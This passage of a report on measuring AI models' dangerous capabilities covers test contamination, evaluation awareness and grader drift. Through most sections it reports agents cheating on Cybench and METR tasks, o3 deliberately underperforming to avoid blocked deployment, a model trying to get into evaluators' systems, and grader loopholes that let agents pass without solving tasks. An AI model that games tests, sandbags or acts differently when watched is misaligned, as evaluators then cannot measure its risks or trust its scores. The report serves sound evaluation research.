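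On a danger test, an error in this direction causes a false alarm. A developer that adds safeguards when a model scores 50% would add them to this model, even though its true ability is only 40%.

Exposure to a test can also lower the score. If a developer trains a model to refuse or forget the tested items, *m* falls below *p*. With *m* at 5% and everything else unchanged, the score is 29.5%, and the developer may rule out a capability the model still has.

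WMDP, the question set on hazardous biology and chemistry, is open to this error. Ho and Berg note that its creators designed it partly to help researchers develop unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If a developer tunes its unlearning method on WMDP and then reports a low WMDP score, the score shows only that the model fails those questions. The model may still have related knowledge that an attacker could reach with different questions. To check, the developer would need to test the model on questions about the same subjects that were not used in training.

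### Answers found during the test

Han and colleagues studied three search agents from Perplexity in mid-2025. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the agents found a copy with the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one, and submitted that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which is less than half a percentage point over the whole test.

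Blocking one site does not remove every copy. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores fell on two of the three tests they studied. Pages published after the release on other sites had probably also helped, although the date filter may have missed some pages.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more leakage on older medical tests. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, their main agent could find answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got about 98% of those right. But across the six tests they examined, the leaks raised scores by at most 4%. The mixture formula explains why a large leak can have a small effect. The agent already scored 72% on MedMCQA without web access, so it would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

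The effect was much larger on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that several developers use to test for dangerous capabilities. Each challenge contains a hidden string, called a flag, which an agent submits to prove it succeeded. The challenges come from past competitions, and participants have posted walkthroughs of many of them.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. The models had web search and, at first, no instruction against looking for the answers. They cheated in 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%), by searching for published solutions or looking for the flag in their own test environment. Counting those passes as failures lowers the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%.

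The 26.1% figure understates what the models can do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges in this first round, 8 of them without cheating. When the researchers told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 20, all without detected cheating. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. Under the strictest instruction, which threatened automatic failure, the 22 models had 174 clean passes in total, up from 132 in the first round.

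An agent may look up an answer that it could have worked out, so a pass obtained by cheating is weak evidence of either ability or inability. A developer that counts these passes as failures could make a dangerous model look safe. Doing so would have lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87% to 35%. It is better to rerun the affected tasks with the shortcut closed. Even a pass without cheating is limited evidence of ability, because the challenges date from 2022 to 2024 and a model may remember a walkthrough from training.

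### Searching the transcripts

An earlier review of Cybench found far less cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search of old transcripts at CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST. They found successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs, which they call a lower bound. The comparable figure from Kouremetis and colleagues is about 15% of all runs, because their 37.1% is a share of passing runs only.

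The two studies differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models, gave them web search tools, and counted some behaviour that CAISI may not have counted. The models in CAISI's transcripts had to reach the web through general coding tools, and only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models in the review, found answers that way. CAISI also discovered that agents had found one flag in a task's configuration file, where it had been included by accident.

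Finding such cases takes more than one method. CAISI has several AI models review each transcript and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that cheating occurred. The reviews became more reliable when the models also had the intended solution. Kouremetis and colleagues started with a single AI judge, but it missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages. They added a program that searches for suspicious commands and competition names, then had people settle the cases where the judge and the program still disagreed.

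Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

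Transcripts can also be unreliable evidence. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI's models an answer key or was an attempt to attack the scoring system, which would be a problem with the grader instead. The independent investigation also found altered transcripts, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately.

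Cutting off internet access would prevent most online look-ups but make some tests less realistic. AISI left internet access on in one set of cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. But an attacker facing a new target would not have a walkthrough, so a tester can keep most of the realism by allowing general web access and using challenges with no published solution.

Adding instructions against cheating takes less work than writing new challenges. In the Cybench study, the strictest wording reduced the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating, and they increasingly searched the test environment instead of the web.

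### Checking what a model remembers

Memorized answers are harder to detect, because a model may recall one without leaving any sign of it in the transcript. Testers have several partial checks.

A marker string is a unique sequence of characters that test developers put in every file of a test. Companies that train models can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. A tester can also ask a model to complete the string. If the model succeeds, it has probably seen a file from the test, though it may not know any of the answers. Failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the test, because someone may have copied the tasks without the marker.

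Searches for matching text have a similar weakness. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small, 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The usual overlap checks missed the reworded questions, and the model scored as well as GPT-4 on the test.

Testers can also use rewording to detect leaks, by changing names, numbers or irrelevant details and checking whether the score falls. Angulo and colleagues recommend fixing the changes before scoring and reporting both scores with their margins of error. A drop larger than chance would explain suggests the model relied on familiar wording or patterns, but it is not proof, because a change meant to be harmless can make a task harder.

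Another check compares a model's scores on tasks written before and after the end of its training data. A lower score on the newer tasks might mean that the model had memorised the older ones, but the question format may also cause or hide such a drop. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that questions written by a language model gave very different results over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same material.

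New tasks also become outdated. BrowseComp tests how well agents find information online, so a model without web access should do badly on it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks without search tools. For that model, BrowseComp had become partly a test of memory. The researchers built a replacement, LiveBrowseComp, and keep updating its questions.

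Readers of published results can seldom tell which checks a developer made. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside test reports. Only 5% fully described controls against the test questions themselves leaking into training, and none covered every kind of contamination in the study's classification. These figures are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

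### METR's comparison of public and private tasks

Keeping tasks private is the most direct way to keep them out of training data, but it stops outsiders from inspecting them. If a suite has both public and private tasks, and a model scores much higher with the public ones included than on the private ones alone, its training data may have included the public tasks.

In March 2026, METR compared models' time horizons with and without the public tasks in its time-horizon suite. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 34 have public instructions and solutions, including 28 of the 157 in HCAST, the largest group, and all five in RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. Removing the public tasks changed most models' time horizons by no more than 5–10%, sometimes upwards. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

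METR then looked at the public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had not solved every time.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: nanoGPT chat training | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: Rust code-contest inference | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
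| RE-Bench: fix embedding | 50% | 100% |

The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. METR doubted that contamination was the cause, though a leak could produce the same pattern. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. RE-Bench tasks mostly involve optimisation, such as making a program faster, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests.

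METR thought the small number of tasks was the more likely explanation. Opus 4.6 was near the top of the suite's range, where a handful of long tasks can change the estimate a lot. The margin of error already ran from roughly half the estimate to roughly double it, so it included the lower figure.

These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they do not rule out every kind of leak. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's statement, and a check for memorised text would not detect training on close imitations. Results for other models offer some further support for METR's view, because the same tasks were public for them too and their time horizons hardly changed.

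Removing the public tasks also changes what the suite measures, because it takes out all of RE-Bench. A cleaner comparison would need private tasks of the same type and length as the public ones. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on those, its RE-Bench results would be evidence of real skill, and excluding RE-Bench would understate its ability to do AI research.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

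The evidence that models remembered the answers was much more direct for SWE-bench Verified, a test of general coding ability. It contains 500 problems from 12 public software projects, and in each problem a model has to fix a bug that human programmers fixed long ago. OpenAI helped to create the test in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty scoring and leaked solutions as the reasons.

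OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. For example, some scoring programs required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. A model with no prior knowledge of the test would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

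Some models appeared to have inside knowledge of the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, over up to 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much specific detail the models recalled, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number.

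OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many problems had leaked or how far scores had risen. Without those numbers, nobody can use the mixture formula to correct the old results. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and weaker signs that models had memorized the problems. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

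Some danger tests have the same weakness as SWE-bench Verified, which is not itself a danger test. Cyber tests often use known flaws in real software. The fixes for these flaws are public, and sometimes working attacks are too. OpenAI advises test developers to put published tasks behind a password, and model developers to filter out any document that contains a marker string.

Its audit also suggests an easy way to detect leaks. A model that passes a task that can't be solved honestly must have had help. AISI saw something similar when it accidentally set up an unsolvable cyber task and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems instead. Testers could include a few unsolvable tasks on purpose.

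### Choosing models by the same score

Choosing among model versions by their test scores can distort the chosen version's score even if every task stays secret. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true ability of 40%, and tests each on 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 49%. With 10,000 tasks, the expected gain from luck is less than one percentage point.

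The problem can get worse when each choice depends on earlier results. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) demonstrated this with random labels, which no method can predict better than chance. An analyst who repeatedly consulted the same held-out data while choosing variables got an apparent accuracy above 60% on that data.

Their remedy limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. If the training score and the held-out score are close, the analyst sees only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added. This allows many more safe uses of the same data, but it requires a large held-out set. On a danger test with 50 tasks, the noise needed to protect the tasks could hide the result.

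Image recognition was a practical test of this worry because researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same public images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

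Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been selecting for luck, as Dwork and colleagues warned, the later improvements would have shrunk or disappeared. Selection does less damage than the simple calculation suggests, partly because similar models tend to pass and fail the same items, so their luck is not independent.

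That result is only partly reassuring for danger tests, because the image benchmarks had at least 10,000 test images each, while many danger tests have fewer than a few hundred tasks. The direction of selection also matters. Evaluators who try several scaffolds and report the highest score will, if anything, overstate the danger, but a developer who chooses the release candidate with the lowest danger score will understate it. In the example with 20 equal versions, the lowest score would average about 31%, although every version's true ability is 40%.

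The usual protection is to use one set of tasks to make choices and another to produce the reported score. METR already does this when it adjusts its scaffold on a small development set before running the main test. A developer choosing between release candidates could likewise test its final choice on tasks it didn't use to make that choice.

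## Can models recognise a familiar test, and does it change their scores?

A model can recognise a test even if none of the tasks or answers leaked. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes a danger score misleading only if it changes the model's performance. Measurements from 2026 suggest that newer models recognise tests more often, and that a model's beliefs about a test can change what it chooses to do. There is much less evidence that recognition lowers measured capability. In the closest case, a contrived test, OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose after the instructions said that a high score would block its release.

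### What gives a test away

Some formats hardly occur outside tests. Few real users ask a question with lettered options, or send an agent to find a secret string and submit it as proof of success. A stock scenario can be just as obvious, such as a fictional company whose files contain both a strict rule and an easy way to break it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) warns that the prompts evaluators write can be recognisable as tests. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) points out that the simulated environment can also be a clue if its tools return inconsistent responses or data. For example, a payroll system might list staff who appear nowhere else in the company's records.

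Models sometimes comment on these clues. According to the forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named its evaluators and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". A honeypot is a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave while evaluators watch.

A model that names an evaluator does not necessarily remember that evaluator's tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that METR saw GPT-5 correctly infer that it was being evaluated but name the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. In OpenAI's own tests, "Redwood" seemed to mean nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

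### Tests of ability and tests of behaviour

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it obeys a rule when breaking it would be easier. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the result is a poor predictor of how it will behave in real use.

Dangerous-capability evaluations examine what a model can do or, in the words of OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, whether it can "plausibly produce the capability being evaluated". A model that recognises such a test can still do its best, as students do in exams, so a tester can announce the test openly. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), nevertheless includes these evaluations among those that recognition threatens. The score is wrong if the model stops trying or misunderstands the test's purpose.

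Most measurements of evaluation awareness come from alignment tests. They show what models detect and how their behaviour changes, but they don't directly measure how much a biology or cyber score would change.

### How often models recognise tests

OpenAI tracked how often o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test, over a stretch of training that rewarded success on tasks and came before any safety training. The share of runs in which it wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests.

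That zero counts only remarks about alignment tests, which a model has little reason to make while solving a hard engineering problem, so it is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI also tracked the broader habit of reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade, reward or monitor the work, which it calls metagaming. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since metagaming also increased in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

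Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test in both its internal activity and its words. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect recognition of the test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

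cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A choice that recognition shaped could be more careful or more reckless than the one the model would otherwise have made.

Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. Neo Research and Anthropic used different tests, so the 60% score does not show that Kimi recognises tests more often than Mythos 5.2.

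OpenAI addressed the problem again on 3 December, in a section of *How we measure alignment* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the company's position, newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect instead of acting as they would in daily use.

Reusing a format probably makes it easier to recognise, because papers and transcripts that describe it build up in training data. None of these measurements isolates that effect, because OpenAI compared stages of training and Anthropic compared models, and both differ in much more than their exposure to old tests. The o3 result also suggests that recognition can grow without practice on a format, since that stretch of training included no alignment tests. A direct study would give one model an old format and an equally realistic new one, and compare how often it recognised each as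 a test.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in real use, on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, which is the opposite of what would have happened if they had been putting on good behaviour for evaluators.

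The gap was largest in the models whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

A capability test could go wrong in the same way. If a model mistakes a virology question for a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, it may decline to answer, and a simple grader would count the refusal as a lack of ability.

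*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a small experiment, which added a line to a honeypot stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. Because the line also revealed what the benchmark measured, the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 behaved well in most honeypots but cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws.

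When a model recognises a test, evaluators can also be left unable to interpret the result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cited strong evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic has also become less certain about its models' behaviour, but it gives a different reason. In September, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It said this reflected the greater uncertainty in its August 2026 Risk Report, after incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. The change is therefore a judgement about what models tend to do, not evidence that recognising tests has lowered their capability scores.

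### Whether it lowers measured capability

Recognising a test can raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the test's answers. An evaluator who looked only at the score would overestimate the model's research skill.

The closest evidence that recognising a test lowers scores comes from questions OpenAI used to look for deliberate underperformance. o3 was told that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs at the end of its capability-focused training, and in 10.8% of runs in the released version. OpenAI thinks the threatened consequences were at least part of the reason.

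OpenAI also ran a version in which a low score, rather than a high one, would block deployment. During the capability-focused training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the version that rewarded a low score. This suggests o3 was responding to the incentive and not just to the word "evaluation".

The test was announced in the instructions, so the experiment does not show that o3 would recognise an unannounced test and underperform on it. A high score on a real dangerous-capability test can also lead to restrictions, but testers don't have to tell the model this.

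A simple formula connects recognition to the score:

observed score = *a* × (1 − *r* × *h*).

Here *a* is the model's success rate when it tries, *r* is the share of attempts in which it recognises the test, and *h* is the share of those attempts that it fails on purpose. If the model never fails on purpose, *h* is zero and the score is accurate, even if the model recognises every test.

Suppose a model would solve 60% of tasks when trying, recognises the test every time, and fails on purpose in 10.8% of attempts, as o3 did. Its score would be about 53.5%. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so evaluators could not tell this fall from chance in a single run. The fall could still put the model below a threshold it would otherwise have passed, which would make a rule-out less reliable.

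Evaluators could look for such a fall by presenting half of a set of matched tasks as a test and the other half as ordinary work. They would need about 900 independent attempts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

### Making tests clearer and more realistic

For a capability test, the easiest precaution is to tell the model exactly what counts as success. This should reduce failures caused by misunderstanding the task, though Hsu and Arnesen showed the effect only in safety tests. It would not prevent deliberate underperformance.

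More realistic environments remove some of the clues. Evaluators can correct inconsistent data, make simulated tools respond as real ones do and base their prompts on real requests. They can then ask a model to sort an equal mix of test and real transcripts. An accuracy near 50% would mean the model was guessing. Higher accuracy would show that clues remain, but not that the model would have noticed them without being asked.

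Tests of dangerous capabilities can never be completely realistic. A tester cannot let an agent attack a working hospital network or ask a volunteer to grow a dangerous virus at home.

### Comparing tests with real use

Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use does not depend on a convincing simulation. OpenAI has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and Sheahan and Carroll studied whether public chat data can help outsiders predict misbehaviour. A developer could compare ability in the same way, by checking whether a model does better programming or defensive security work for its users than in tests. If it does, the tests may be missing some of its ability.

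Using real tasks works less well for the most dangerous skills, because no ordinary job closely resembles building a biological weapon, and safeguards block many related requests. Real tasks also vary in difficulty and often have no grader. Customer data arrives only after release, although a developer can collect some data earlier from its own staff.

### Training the model further

A developer can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks, rewarding correct answers, and then test it on new ones. If the score jumps after very little training, the ability was probably there already and the first test failed to bring it out.

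If a model's score rises after training, it is hard to tell whether the training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one. Giving the same training to a model known to be weaker helps, since both should improve if the training teaches the skill, but the stronger model may also learn faster. A score that stays low does not prove inability, because the training may have been too short or the tasks badly chosen.

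This check also requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack, and correct answers to train it on. For the most dangerous tasks, reliable answers may not exist, and collecting them could be hazardous.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, grading or reasons to do badly. OpenAI's measurements of o3 depended on this method, but some remarks were hard to recognise because words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" gradually came to refer to oversight from outside the scenario. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot these uses.

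Models also comment on grading outside tests. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies to real users, so such a comment does not prove that the model has correctly identified a test.

The absence of remarks about oversight in a model's reasoning is harder to interpret than their presence. In a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify records, metagaming (reasoning about oversight) fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of the capability-focused training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Training a model not to make such remarks could make this harder to determine, because the model might still recognise tests without writing that it did.

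Anthropic's readings of a model's internal activity are one way to check whether it recognises a test without saying so. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos showed such recognition with no trace of it in its written reasoning. But a judge still has to interpret the readings, and a link between recognition and a choice does not show how well the model would have done if it had not recognised the test.

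## How do graders drift, and how is drift caught?

Even if a model does its best on tasks it has never seen, grading mistakes can make its score misleading. A constant error does limited harm to comparisons between models because it affects them all in roughly the same way. Grader drift is worse because a change in scoring from one release to the next looks like a change in the models. Several studies from 2026 measured the effect of moving an AI judge to a newer version. In one case, the change reversed most of the judge's decisions.

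### Programs, AI judges and experts

A scoring program is the cheapest and most consistent grader. It might compare an answer with a stored one, run tests on code, or check that an agent has found a secret string. Its code stays the same unless someone edits it, but the meaning of a pass can still change. A new model may pass the checks without doing the task, or a website the task relies on may change its layout.

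An AI judge can grade work that has no single right answer, such as a laboratory protocol. Developers may replace the judge with a newer model, or its provider may update or withdraw it. Someone may also edit the rubric, the written grading instructions, and even a small edit can change the grades. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For four of the models, deleting one sentence from the instructions, a warning against inflating or deflating scores, raised the share of papers each would accept by 8 to 21 percentage points.

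Experts can notice problems that a rubric leaves out, but they are slow and expensive, and when they leave, their replacements may have different standards. How closely experts agree depends on the work. Three experts agreed closely in Jin, Zhang and colleagues' *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical and biological dangers. Their intraclass correlations were 0.91 and 0.85 on two kinds of score, where 1 is perfect agreement. Conference reviewers agree much less. Across 36,464 papers, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

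Switching from one kind of grader to another can also change a score. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically, probably because automatic scoring checks fewer things.

All three kinds of grader can struggle with answers unlike those they have handled before. Evaluators check a grader on the answers available at the time, but later models write longer and more skilled answers, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

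### How grading errors change a score

For a grader, sensitivity is the probability that it passes a correct answer, and specificity is the probability that it fails a wrong one. If *p* is the share of attempts that are really correct, then

observed pass rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Suppose *p*, the share of attempts that are correct, is 20% and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. Correct attempts contribute 19 percentage points to the pass rate and wrong ones contribute 4, for a total of 23%. If specificity falls to 85%, wrong attempts contribute 12 points and the pass rate rises to 31%, with no change in the model.

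False passes matter most for weak models, which give more wrong answers. As models improve, a grader that fails correct work becomes the bigger problem and the greater threat to a rule-out. If *p* is 60%, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 70% lowers the pass rate from 59% to 44%. A developer that adds safeguards once the pass rate reaches 50% would then leave them off a model that needs them.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards:

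*p* = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a pass rate of 31%, sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 85%, this gives 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%, which is correct. But an evaluator who still believes specificity is 95% gets 29%.

The correction is impossible if the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. When their sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible values, such as an estimate of −6% from a pass rate of 10% and a specificity of 85%. In that case, either chance lowered the pass rate in that run or the grader's specificity on these answers is higher than the evaluator thought.

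Even a good grader leaves a lot of uncertainty because its error rates are estimates. Suppose an evaluator measures them on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, then grades 100 attempts by a new model. In the example above, the corrected figure of 20% would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 35%.

The formula also requires the grader's error rate to be the same on the new model's answers as on the answers used to check the grader. This stops being true when a model learns to fool the grader.

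### Work that passes without solving the task

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of common faults in tests of AI agents. They applied it to ten popular tests and found scoring faults in seven.

In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests. About 38% of the airline tasks deliberately ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on these tasks the scoring program passes any agent that leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, kept its checks in a password-protected archive, but agents could overwrite the files without the password. An agent could score 100% without solving anything by replacing each check with one that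 always passed.

Similar faults affected CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications through known security flaws. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scoring program looked only for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. This inflated the success rate by 32.5%. Another check was meant to show that an agent had tricked the application into contacting a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues blocked this shortcut.

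OSWorld, a test of computer use, had the opposite problem. Its scoring programs checked for specific elements on live web pages. The sites later changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and lowered the score of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. On a dangerous-capability test, the same fault could hide a capability even if no one had changed the grader.

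Evaluators can catch the crudest faults with little effort by checking, before each release, that an agent that does nothing fails every task and that a known correct solution passes each one. These checks would have exposed the fault in τ-bench and probably the broken pages in OSWorld, but they would not reveal a shortcut that only a more capable model can find.

METR (2026) had that problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives two examples. Sol sometimes made intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and it once extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

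METR's standard method counts flagged cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far above the limit of about 16 hours for reliable measurements with METR's suite. Excluding the runs that involved cheating discarded data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

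As with the Cybench challenges, no scoring rule can determine what Sol would have done without the shortcuts, so the model would have to retry the same tasks with the loopholes closed.

Gaming is easier to prevent when the agent cannot reach the scoring system. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, a separate evaluation agent uses standard code to calculate each score on data hidden from the agent being tested. An auditing agent then reads every transcript for signs of gaming. The researchers checked the auditor against human judgement, which matters because an AI auditor can drift too.

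### When a new model takes over as judge

The best measurements of drift in AI judges come from having them grade essays, research proposals and conference papers. These texts aren't dangerous, but the judge applies a rubric to open-ended text, just as it does in a biology test.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models graded 2,377 student essays. Replacing an older model with a newer one changed how severely the judge graded in all five cases studied, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The usual check for an AI judge, its correlation with human graders, did not reveal how severe each judge was. The correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Repeating the grading and averaging the scores made a judge more consistent but no more accurate.

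Guo found a much larger change in reviews of conference papers. On a sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would have accepted 82%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, would have accepted 12%. Human reviewers accepted 31%. The two Claude versions differed by 52 percentage points on a random sample of 183 papers, and two versions of Google's Gemini differed by a similar amount. Regrading the same papers with the same version changed at most five decisions.

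Guo tried to remove the difference by telling both versions of Opus that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92%, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. So a developer cannot assume that stating the pass mark more clearly will make two judges apply it the same way.

Part of the change came from the newer model finding more weaknesses. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and another AI model found that the papers' text supported a similar share of each version's criticisms. When Guo gave both versions the same written critiques to score, with the original scores removed, the acceptance rate was 35 points lower for critiques by Opus 5.5 than for those by Opus 4.6. The stricter scores may therefore reflect more careful reviewing, in which case the old scores were too generous.

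Newer judges are not always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. They fixed their main analyses in advance and found that the change between versions was different for each model.

| Judge | Main change | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
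| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient overall | 37% | Recalibrate the scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Ranked proposals differently | 39% | Grade everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Gave 93% of proposals the same score | 59% | Do not use the new judge |

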